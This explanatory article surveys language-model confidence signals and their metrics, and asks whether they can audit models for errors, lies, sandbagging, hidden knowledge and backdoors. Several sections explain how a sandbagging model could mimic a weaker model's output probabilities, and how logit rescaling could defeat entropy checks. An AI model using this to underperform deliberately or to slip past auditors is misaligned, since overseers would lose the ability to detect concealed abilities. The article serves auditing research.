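# Can model confidence signals serve as general auditing tools for language models?

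## What confidence signals are and what an auditor would use them for

A confidence signal is a number that people use to estimate how sure a language model is of an output. It can come from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, a percentage it states on request, the agreement among several answers to the same question, or activations, the intermediate values inside the network. Researchers developed these signals mostly to catch wrong answers. Auditors, who have to establish what a model does or knows without relying on its developer's claims, would also like to use them as evidence of lies, deliberately poor test results, concealed abilities and memorised text. Most early evidence for the signals comes from questions with known answers, and how far it applies to other tasks has to be tested.

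### Next-token probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, word-pieces that often run to three or four characters. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a score, the logit z, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. For example, after "The capital of France is", a model with enough world knowledge assigns a higher probability to "Paris" than to "Tokyo" (Katz, 2026, *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*). Before the softmax step, the program divides the logits by a setting called temperature. A temperature above one flattens the distribution, and a temperature below one sharpens it. Unless the program always picks the most probable token,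 two runs on the same question can produce different answers.

Two quantities from information theory summarise the distribution. The surprisal of a token with probability p is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Entropy is the average surprisal over all candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities, H = −Σ p log p. It is low when one token holds nearly all the probability and highest when every token is equally probable.

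### The five signals

Token confidence is a score computed from these probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. Since every further token shrinks the product, many researchers use the average log-probability per token instead. Raising e to that average gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, also known as inverse perplexity. A three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and a ten-token answer with 0.9 at every step have similar products, 0.36 and 0.35, but their geometric means are 0.71 and 0.9. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists single-token probability, sequence likelihood, length-normalised likelihood and inverse perplexity as versions in use, so "the model's token probability" does not fully specify a measurement. Katz cites earlier work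 showing that a model spreads probability over variants of one answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", so the score can understate the model's confidence in the fact.

Verbal confidence is the certainty a model states in words or numbers when asked. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full response, asks for a score from 0 to 100, and divides it by 100. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ask for the answer and the confidence in a single reply, which avoids a second call. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) repeats the request several times and averages the numbers.

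P(True) comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They show the model a question and a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. They then read the probability of each option. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, normalise the two:

P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

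The proposed answer is usually one the same model has just written. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests, the score was typically near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, and calibration improved when it included some. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on short-answer tasks. Some later work uses the name P(True) more loosely. Meyer and colleagues had access only to text, so they had their models write P(True) as a number in a second call. This makes it a form of verbal confidence about a fixed answer.

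Sampling agreement starts from repeated answers to one question. Matta and colleagues draw 16 answers, group those with the same meaning, and take as the confidence of an answer the share of the samples that fall in its group. Semantic entropy measures the same thing with more attention to how the remaining answers spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and put two of them in one cluster if each implies the other, a judgement they leave to a second language model. They then compute the entropy over clusters:

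SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c)

P(c) is the total probability of the answers in cluster c or, in a "discrete" variant, the share of answers in that cluster. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If seven of ten answers named G12C and three named G12D, discrete semantic entropy would be 0.61 in natural-log units. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different meaning.

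An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict a property such as correctness. To train a probe for correctness, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, store the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token, and fit weights w and b so that σ(w·h + b) predicts whether the answer was right, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Farquhar and colleagues use this kind of probe on the final hidden state as a baseline. Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor, which they call P(IK), for "I know", to predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They fine-tuned the entire model along with the added output, and obtained labels by sampling 30 answers to each question and counting the correct ones.

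| Signal | Access it needs | Cost for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Token probabilities | Almost none, since the model computes them anyway |
| Verbal confidence | Text only | None, or one short extra call |
| P(True) | Probabilities of the two options | One extra call, longer with examples in the prompt |
| Sampling agreement | Text only; probabilities optional | Three to sixteen extra answers in these studies, plus the comparison of meanings |
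| Activation probe | Internal activations and labelled training cases | Almost none after training |

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 confidence methods into token-level, consistency-level and self-verbalized ones. It puts P(True) in the last group even though P(True) is computed from a token probability, so the categories are not strict. Which signals an auditor can use often depends on access to the model. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* notes that many companies do not publish token probabilities for their models, and outsiders without the weights cannot train a probe. Farquhar and colleagues devised their discrete variant because GPT-4 exposed neither probabilities nor hidden states when they ran their experiments. An auditor cannot simply substitute an available signal for an unavailable one, because the signals often disagree. For example,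 *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes that separate right from wrong answers on items where verbal confidence hardly does.

### Audits and audit targets

An audit is an assessment by a party other than the developer, whose conclusion others are meant to rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats auditing as third-party assessment of whole companies' safety and security practices, and sorts audits by level of assurance. Confidence signals belong to a narrower part of the work, in which the auditor examines a model and tries to establish some property of it or its output, called the audit target.

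The literature on confidence signals discusses six targets. A factual error is a false answer, whatever its cause. Lying is asserting something that conflicts with what the model represents as true, so a false answer given out of ignorance does not count. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, such as answering questions about dangerous chemistry badly when the model could answer them well. Hidden knowledge is information or ability that the model has but does not reveal in its ordinary answers. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Memorised text is a passage from the training data that the model can reproduce, which interests people who investigate copyright, privacy, or the leaking of test questions into training data.

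An auditor can often check for factual error by looking up the truth, unlike the other five. No reference book records whether a model is holding back or which trigger its training planted, so researchers test detectors for such properties on model organisms, which are models trained on purpose to show a known behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) supplies 56 model organisms with various hidden behaviours, and some of these models were also trained not to confess. Its investigator, an automated agent with a configurable set of tools, worked best with tools that send the model varied prompts and read its replies. Success depended heavily on how the behaviour was implanted, and some tools that performed well by themselves did not help the agent.

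A single confidence signal is appealing because it could avoid the limits of other auditing methods. An investigation by an agent takes many calls and has to start over for each model. A purpose-built detector needs labelled examples of what it detects, and none exist for a backdoor that nobody has found yet. Token probabilities, by contrast, come with text the model generates anyway, and sampling agreement needs no reference answer. A signature is a pattern in the signal that marks a property, such as unusually low entropy on a memorised passage. If one such signal had a reliable signature for each target, an auditor could run the same low-compute check on every new release and compare companies on the same scale.

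### Measures of a detector

Whether a signal works depends on the measure used. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as one half. Positive cases are those the auditor wants to catch. If these are wrong answers, the detector gives higher scores to answers with lower confidence. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence value would not change it.

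An auditor has to choose a threshold and flag the cases beyond it. The true positive rate is the share of positive cases flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases flagged. Many detection studies fix the false positive rate at a low value, such as 1%, and report the true positive rate at that setting. This figure is more informative than AUROC when the target is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are lies and that a detector catches 90% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 lies and 495 honest answers, so about five in six flagged answers are honest. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag only 99 honest answers. AUROC can hide this difference because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no auditor would use.

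Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

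ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

The result depends on the bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Matta and colleagues use 20 bins and square the gaps. Values from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

The Brier score takes both sides into account. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always states 0.5 scores 0.25. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out a split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

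Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

π(p) is the share of right answers among all cases with stated probability p, and π is the share of right answers overall. Reliability is the average of (p − π(p))². Despite its name, it is a penalty, and it is zero under perfect calibration. Resolution is the average of (π(p) − π)², which is larger when the signal separates answers into groups with more widely differing success rates. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), which depends only on how often the model is right.

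### Two signals on the same hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 right. Signal A is 0.30 for every answer. Signal B is 0.9 for every right answer and 0.4 for every wrong one.

All of A's predictions fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.30, so its ECE is zero. There are 30 × 70 = 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. B's predictions fall in two bins. The 30 right answers have an accuracy of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, a gap of 0.1. The 70 wrong answers have an accuracy of 0 and a confidence of 0.4, a gap of 0.4. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.31. B gives the right answer higher confidence in all 2,100 pairs, so its AUROC is 1.

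| Measure | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.31 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong answers caught without a false alarm | 0 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Reliability (a penalty) | 0 | 0.115 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.115 |

An auditor who has to decide which answers to distrust needs B, because any threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 separates the 70 wrong answers from the rest. With A, the auditor can only accept or reject all hundred answers, and would have had to know the accuracy beforehand to arrive at 0.30. Yet a comparison by ECE alone, which studies of calibration sometimes use, would favor A.

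B's fault is also easy to repair. Guo and colleagues describe histogram binning, which replaces each confidence value with the share of correct predictions in its bin on a separate labelled set. This turns B's 0.9 into 1 and its 0.4 into 0, but leaves A's 0.30 unchanged. The difference also shows in the Brier score, which Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, writes as the sum of three penalties: one for a spread of forecasts that does not match the spread of outcomes, one for imperfect correlation with the outcomes, and one for a wrong average. B correlates perfectly with the outcomes. Its score of 0.115 consists of 0.0525 for too narrow a spread and 0.0625 for an average of 0.55 instead of the correct 0.30, and a linear rescaling removes both penalties. A's score of 0.21 comes entirely from its lack of spread, which rescaling cannot fix.

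Calibration still matters whenever someone reads the number as a probability or carries a threshold from one setting to another. An auditor who read B's values as probabilities would expect 55 right answers where there are 30, and a rule brought over from another model, such as "flag everything below 0.35", would flag nothing. Correcting the calibration depends on labelled cases from the same distribution as the cases under audit, and for lying or sandbagging those are the hardest thing to get.

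Even a perfect calibration score applies only to the mix of cases it was measured on. Matta and colleagues, who use a constant predictor like A in their argument, add that a signal can be well calibrated on a whole benchmark and badly calibrated on parts of it. Suppose 50 of the hundred questions were medical, with 5 answered correctly, and the other 50 were geographical, with 25 answered correctly. A would be off by 0.20 in each half and still have an overall ECE of zero.

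A constant forecast can also get a better Brier score than an informative one. Siegert constructs a forecaster who states the correct probability of an event in five situations but states 1 in a sixth, where the correct probability is 0.55. The event happens 30% of the time overall. The forecaster's reliability penalty (0.034) exceeds the resolution (0.029), so always stating 0.30 would get a better Brier score. But the forecaster still ranks the six situations correctly, so an auditor could correct the one wrong value and use the forecasts.

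Real measurements show the same conflict in a milder form. Meyer and colleagues tested the model DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Three-sample agreement had the better ECE, at 0.064 against 0.133 for their stated version of P(True), but P(True) had the better AUROC, at 0.920 against 0.765. The model made only nine errors, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

### Early history

Research on confidence in neural networks predates large language models. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier of an older design with a 110-layer network. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the newer one was more accurate but much too confident. They found that scaling the logits by a single fitted temperature was surprisingly effective at restoring calibration on most of their image and document datasets. Their networks chose from a fixed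 list of classes, so each prediction had one probability and the same answer could not appear in different wordings. According to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), research next turned to pretrained language models such as BERT, which Desai and Durrett found in 2020 to be better calibrated than models without pretraining.

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, asked whether language models can evaluate their own answers. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt displayed lettered options, but much less so when they replaced one option with "none of the above". Models trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses people prefer, looked badly miscalibrated until the researchers raised the temperature to 2.5. On open-ended questions,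 responses with a P(True) above one half were right far more often than responses in general. The paper introduced two of the field's standard tools, P(True) and the trained predictor P(IK), and showed early on that calibration depends on the format of the question.

Farquhar and colleagues brought sampling agreement to a wide audience in 2024. They tested semantic entropy on five question sets with six open models from three families. Across the 30 combinations, its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for the probe. The probe did worse when it was trained on questions from a different dataset, a problem semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training.

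### Three claims that need separate evidence

"This signal detects errors" can mean several things. The most modest claim is that the signal works on a particular task in a particular model. The claim has to name the task because performance can vary widely between tasks, even in the same model. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia questions alone and obtained an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. In the same model, this predictor reached 0.606 on Lambada, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Training on Lambada and other tasks as well raised that figure to 0.853, so the model did carry the relevant information and the trivia-trained predictor had missed most of it.

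A cross-model claim is that a signal works in models beyond those it was established in. Farquhar and colleagues provide some support for this, since the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the three model families and across sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. But an AUROC computed within each model shows only that the signal ranks that model's answers well. An auditor who wants one threshold for all models also needs a semantic entropy of 0.6, for example, to mean the same thing in each, and the AUROCs don't establish that. Probes have the further problem that their weights apply to the activations of one network and have no fixed meaning in another.

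Calling a confidence signal a general auditing tool implies that if it detects errors, it will also detect lies, sandbagging, backdoors or memorised text. Success on one of these targets gives little reason to expect success on another, because different causes can leave different traces or none. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors a model learned consistently from its training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies in pursuit of a reward. Their measure, semantic entropy, is zero when a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, whether that answer is true or a lie. To use it to detect lies, an auditor would need a reason to think that a lying model varies its answers more than an honest one does, and then a test on models that lie.

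## What produces a confidence signal and what it could reveal in principle

Token probabilities come from training on text, but later training and specialised neurons alter them before an auditor reads them. Verbal confidence comes from a partly separate process. These origins limit what the signals can reveal, and more careful measurement can't remove some of those limits.

### How training shapes the probabilities

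Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and its product is a base model. The training program takes the surprisal of each token that actually came next as the loss, and adjusts the weights to lower the average. This average, the cross-entropy loss, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that in some context one continuation follows 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. If the model gives the more common one probability q, its average loss is

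L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The loss is 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, so both too little and too much confidence raise it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends this argument to whole responses. One can adjust a model's output by multiplying every response probability above a certain threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. If the model gives the responses above the threshold too much or too little total probability, moving s slightly away from 1 would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore learn it during training. The argument rules out large miscalibration only at a single threshold, a weaker property than a low ECE.

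Calibration of this kind means that a model's probabilities match how often statements appear in text, whether or not they are true. If nine in ten documents on a question repeat the same misconception, a base model that predicts them well gives the misconception a probability of about 0.9. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions.

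Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, has different incentives. Reinforcement learning scores whole responses and makes high-scoring ones more likely. If answer A earns a point 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, a model that gives A with probability q earns 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) on average. This is highest at q = 1, so the reward pushes the model toward always giving A, whereas the cross-entropy loss pushed it toward giving A with probability 0.7. Many developers weaken this effect by adding a penalty for moving far from the base model.

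Histograms in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues had to divide the logits of GPT-4o, a post-trained model, by 4.1 to calibrate it on multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. In a choice between two options, that correction turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.75, so the original probabilities were much too extreme. They were still informative about which answers were right, since the corrected probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90.

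A poorly calibrated model can also make fewer errors than a well-calibrated one. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would assert no falsehoods, but its output would no longer match the frequencies of ordinary text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests that post-training often reduces errors while worsening calibration. An auditor's confidence threshold fitted before a round of post-training may therefore be wrong afterwards, even if the model's knowledge has not changed.

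### Mechanisms inside the network

Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, change how spread out the next-token distribution is but hardly affect which token ranks highest. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies them in five model families, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Before a model computes its logits, layer normalisation rescales the final activation vector to a standard size. An entropy neuron adds a large component to this vector in a direction that the output matrix maps almost to zero, so it barely affects any logit directly. But the added component makes the vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the rest of it more, and the logits move closer together, as they would at a higher temperature. For example, if two candidate tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the preferred one has a probability of 0.88. Halving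 both logits lowers that probability to 0.73 and leaves the order unchanged.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value, once with the normalisation factor free to change and once with the factor fixed. Fixing it removed a substantial part of the effect of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. When they gave the model passages that repeated the same 100 tokens, entropy fell sharply on the repeat, and capping one entropy neuron at its earlier average lowered entropy by up to a further 70%. The neuron had been keeping entropy up, which adds little loss when the prediction is right and prevents a large loss when it is confidently wrong. An entropy value therefore reflects these adjustments as well as the evidence for an answer, and repeated text in the prompt can change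 it.

Recall and uncertainty seem to depend on largely the same parts of the network. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained P(IK) probes on eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. In one experiment, they blanked out the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", then restored the original activations at one location at a time. When this brought back the correct answer, it usually brought back the probe's confidence to a similar degree. In another experiment, they switched off individual layers. The effects on accuracy and on the probe matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, though the match was loose, with a median R² of 0.33. Switching off a layer can also damage a model's language in general, so both measures could change even if they don't share a specific mechanism. If uncertainty does arise from recall,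 it should help detect failures of recall, but there is less reason to expect it to reveal when a model recalls the right answer and then gives a different one.

Verbal confidence uses information that the network computes before anyone asks for a rating. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced it in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions with short answers. They used activation steering, adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model writes its rating. This changed the stated confidence. Replacing a high-confidence question's activations at that line break with those from a low-confidence question lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Blocking the rating position from reading the question and answer directly had no more effect than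 a control.

The stored evaluation is not just a copy of token confidence. Log-probabilities explained only 8.4% of the variance in verbal confidence, and were slightly better than verbal confidence at detecting right answers (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could decode correctness and confidence at positions where steering had no effect, so decoding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it.

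Models appear to act on their confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 1,000 four-option questions and recorded its confidence in each answer. They then added a fifth option, to abstain, which it chose 56.6% of the time. The earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty, the availability of relevant documents or question wording did. In Gemma 3 27B, steering changed the abstention rate from 66.5% when pushed hardest toward low confidence to 7.0% when pushed hardest toward high confidence. The researchers attribute about two thirds of this effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers.

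One weakness is that their steering direction may contain a tendency to choose the abstention option as well as a belief about the answer, because they derived it by comparing questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option. Evidence that does not depend on steering supports the view that verbal and token confidence reflect partly different internal information. In all four models they analysed, the two correlated only moderately, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped to predict abstention when the other was already in the statistical model, though verbal confidence was worse at identifying right answers.

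### Four cases an auditor would want to separate

A model's answer may be a known truth, a guess, a lie, or a sincere falsehood. The model represents both known truths and sincere falsehoods as true, but sincere falsehoods are false. A model lies when it asserts something it represents as false, and it guesses when it represents no answer as true. "Represents as true" means that the network encodes the statement as true and relies on it when the model has no reason to mislead.

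The table shows what each signal should look like if it works as intended. These predictions follow from the definitions. Measured results on detecting lies and trained false beliefs come later. A rehearsed lie is one fixed by training or the prompt, and an improvised lie is one the model makes up each time.

| Signal | Known truth | Guess | Lie | Sincere falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | High | Low | High if rehearsed, often lower if improvised | High |
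| Verbal confidence | High | Low | High if the lie extends to the rating | High |
| P(True) | High | Middling | Low if the model judges the answer honestly, high if it keeps up the lie | High |
| Sampling agreement | High | Low | High if rehearsed, low if improvised | High |
| Probe for correctness | High | Low | Unclear when its training data contain only honest errors | High |

A single threshold cannot separate the four cases because it divides answers into only two groups. Adding thresholds would not help when different cases have the same score. Suppose sampling agreement is 0.95 for known truths, rehearsed lies and sincere falsehoods, and 0.40 for guesses and improvised lies. A threshold of 0.7 flags the guesses and improvised lies and passes the rest. A threshold of 0.3 flags nothing, and one of 0.97 flags everything.

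Known truths and sincere falsehoods can match on every signal, including the activations. For example, when a public office changes hands, a fixed-weight model that still names the previous holder goes from stating a known truth to stating a sincere falsehood, but the same prompt produces exactly the same activations and probabilities. An auditor can only tell the difference by checking the outside world. In practice, many falsehoods concern rare facts that the model represents only weakly, and its confidence in them may be lower. Teplica and colleagues also found questions on which the probe was confident but the model was wrong, and they suggest that in some of these cases the probe tracked the computation of the wrong answer.

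### Two models with the same outputs

A similar argument applies to lies and concealed abilities. Suppose an auditor uses a set of prompts X, and two models A and B have the same distribution of outputs on all of them:

P_A(y | x) = P_B(y | x) for every prompt x in X and every output y

Then any statistic T computed from these distributions satisfies T(P_A) = T(P_B). This covers token confidence, entropy and sampling agreement. It also covers verbal confidence and P(True) if X includes the follow-up prompts that ask for them. A test based on such statistics flags both models equally often. If A is honest and B is not, the test's true positive rate equals its false positive rate, and its AUROC is 0.5. In statistical terms, the difference between A and B is not identifiable from these observations.

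Model A might answer 40% of a set of chemistry questions correctly because it knows little chemistry. A developer could train a more knowledgeable model B to reproduce A's output probabilities on such questions. If the training succeeded perfectly, both models would show the same low scores and high entropy, although only B was sandbagging. Drawing more samples, or choosing each prompt in response to earlier answers, would not help an auditor tell the models apart as long as every prompt was a question of this kind.

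Real imitations are rarely perfect. Suppose that for each independent answer, the probability of any event differs by at most δ between the two models. Over n answers, the test's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most nδ. With δ = 0.005 and 20 answers, this gap is at most 10 percentage points. A large enough sample may reveal even a small difference, but the auditor still needs to know which pattern indicates sandbagging, and usually has no honest version of the model to compare against.

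The argument leaves an auditor three options. The auditor could test prompts outside X, which may make the models behave differently, as a backdoor's trigger would. The auditor could also use any knowledge of the training that makes perfect imitation implausible, or observe more than the models' outputs.

Activations are the most obvious addition. The final activations determine the token probabilities, so they contain at least as much information, and two networks can produce the same probabilities through different computations. In the chemistry example, B might compute the right answer in its middle layers and suppress it later, while A never computes it. A probe trained on suitable examples could detect that difference. But an auditor still could not use activations to distinguish a known truth from a sincere falsehood in the public office example, or to distinguish the two models if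 their activations on X also match.

How much a model's activations reveal beyond its outputs depends on the property being predicted. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered. The probes explained 58% of the variance in token confidence and 39% in verbal confidence, including much variance in each measure that the other did not explain. They predicted correctness slightly less well than token confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.62.

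### The impossibility result in "Epistemic Observability"

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) uses two theorems to argue for a stronger limit, that a supervisor who sees only text cannot reliably tell honest answers from plausible fabrications.

The representational theorem assumes that a model's response depends only on the query q. It then compares two possible worlds. In one, q has an answer, and in the other it has none. Their example is a question about the conclusions of a 2021 study by a Dr. Yamamoto, who may or may not exist. They call a model epistemically honest if it gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε when there is one, and abstains with probability at least 1 − ε when there is not. Because the model sees the same query in both worlds, its response probabilities are also the same. Honesty in both would require

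π(correct answer | q) + π(abstain | q) ≥ 2(1 − ε)

which is greater than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5. No probability distribution can satisfy this.

In the learnability theorem, the model can consult documents about the world, but its supervisor can do only a limited amount of checking. If detecting a fabricated answer would take more checking than that, the supervisor observes the same thing and gives the same reward whether the answer is true or false. Training then gives the model no reason to answer when the answer is true and abstain when it is false. Mason and Anand add that a chain of judges does not help if each sees only what the previous one passed on. They conclude that when a developer releases only text, outside auditors cannot verify honesty for themselves.

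The proofs follow from their assumptions, but the representational theorem does not depend on the supervisor seeing only text. It holds because the model has the same response probabilities in both worlds. Entropy is calculated from those probabilities, so the theorem would still hold if the supervisor also saw entropy values. Mason and Anand note that letting the model use outside information as it answers would address this problem, but their experiments mostly test entropy.

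The theorem also doesn't describe most questions in an audit. It holds the model fixed while the world changes, whereas real models learn from text about the actual world. If Dr. Yamamoto's study exists and other papers discuss it, training can leave traces of it in the weights. An auditor also needs the model to be honest only in the actual world. The assumption of a fixed model fits better when the training text contains no trace of the difference between the possible worlds, as with events after the training data end, and it fails when the model can search for the answer.

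The learnability theorem concerns answers that nobody has the resources to check. A model could still learn from checkable questions to abstain when its internal uncertainty is high, and then do the same on uncheckable ones. The machine-checked proof shows only that identical observations produce identical training updates, and Mason and Anand describe the step from there to dishonest behaviour as informal. They also limit the result to supervision during deployment. An auditor working before release can choose questions with known answers and spend hours on each. But the assumption that checking is impractical is more realistic for sandbagging or a concealed belief, because the auditor cannot look up the answer.

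Both theorems rule out guaranteed success in particular cases, but they allow detection that works better than chance on average. In Mason and Anand's own tests, response length alone had an AUROC of 0.63, so the text carried some information about fabrication, even if a careful deceiver could remove it.

### What the accompanying experiments found

Mason and Anand report that models from four families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) usually stated higher confidence in fabricated answers than in other answers. The AUCs were 0.28 to 0.36, where a value below 0.5 indicates this reversal. They give no sample size or breakdown, so the precision of these values is unknown. Many of the fabrications answered questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented syndrome, and confidence was highest on the plausible inventions. The reversal may be specific to such questions, since Kumaran,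 Conmy and colleagues found that confidence was higher for correct answers on trivia. An auditor would need to know which kind of question was involved before reversing the score to correct for this.

In the paper's entropy experiment, four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each answered 100 questions with known answers and 100 designed to provoke fabrication, for a total of 800 responses. Average entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a pooled AUC of 0.757. This is different from separating right answers from wrong ones, because a correct refusal to answer an unanswerable question still counts on the unanswerable side. Mason and Anand note that such refusals have low entropy, like confident correct answers.

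They then asked how much accuracy would improve if someone checked the most suspicious responses and replaced any fabrications with abstentions. The random column is calculated from the 75.8% accuracy without checks, assuming that every error found counts as corrected.

| Share of responses checked | Random choice | Choice by length | Choice by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% |
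| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% |

Entropy was useful for choosing what to check, but it beat response length by only 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. It also failed on citations, where invented references had lower entropy than real ones. Adding a lookup for cited sources raised accuracy at the 30% level to 91.8%. Even apart from citations, the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the signal. One figure caption describes high entropy in plausible fabrications, and another describes lower entropy in fabricated responses. An auditor would have to establish whether high or low entropy indicates fabrication before using the signal, because reversing the direction would turn an AUC of 0.757 into 0.243.

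The four models' entropy values ranked the questions similarly by uncertainty, with an average rank correlation of 0.762. Mason and Anand take this as evidence that the signal depends more on the question than on the model. Such a signal is useful for finding questions likely to provoke fabrication, but less useful for detecting whether a particular model is lying, because it would be similar in an honest model. In five further models, for which Mason and Anand had only the five most probable tokens at each step, AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 and the correlation between models was lower, at 0.36.

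Mason and Anand prefer entropy to text because, they argue, standard training cannot change entropy without affecting correctness. Entropy neurons are evidence against such a tight connection, since they change entropy with little effect on which token is most probable. A developer could also divide all logits by a constant before releasing the probabilities. If the model always picks the most probable token, its answers would stay the same but the entropy values would change, and a threshold set beforehand would no longer apply. The paper leaves open whether training could make entropy misleading only on selected questions.

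## Experiments on whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Detecting factual errors is the best case for using confidence as an auditing tool, because researchers can test the signals on ordinary questions with reference answers. In most experiments, the signals rank right answers above wrong ones more often than chance would. The advantage varies with the task, the prompt and the scoring method, so the same kind of signal can look useful in one study and nearly worthless in another.

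### A pre-registered comparison of three signals

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared verbal confidence, activation probes and sampling agreement in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Four of the models were instruction-tuned, and the fifth was the base version of the largest. The researchers pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and the rules for passing each test in advance, which keeps researchers from choosing whichever analysis turns out best. Three of the six question sets tested factual recall: PopQA questions about well-known subjects, PopQA questions about obscure ones, and deliberately difficult short questions from SimpleQA. The other three contained school arithmetic from GSM8K, easy problems from MATH and hard problems from MATH. Each of the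 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions, 100 of them for the final test.

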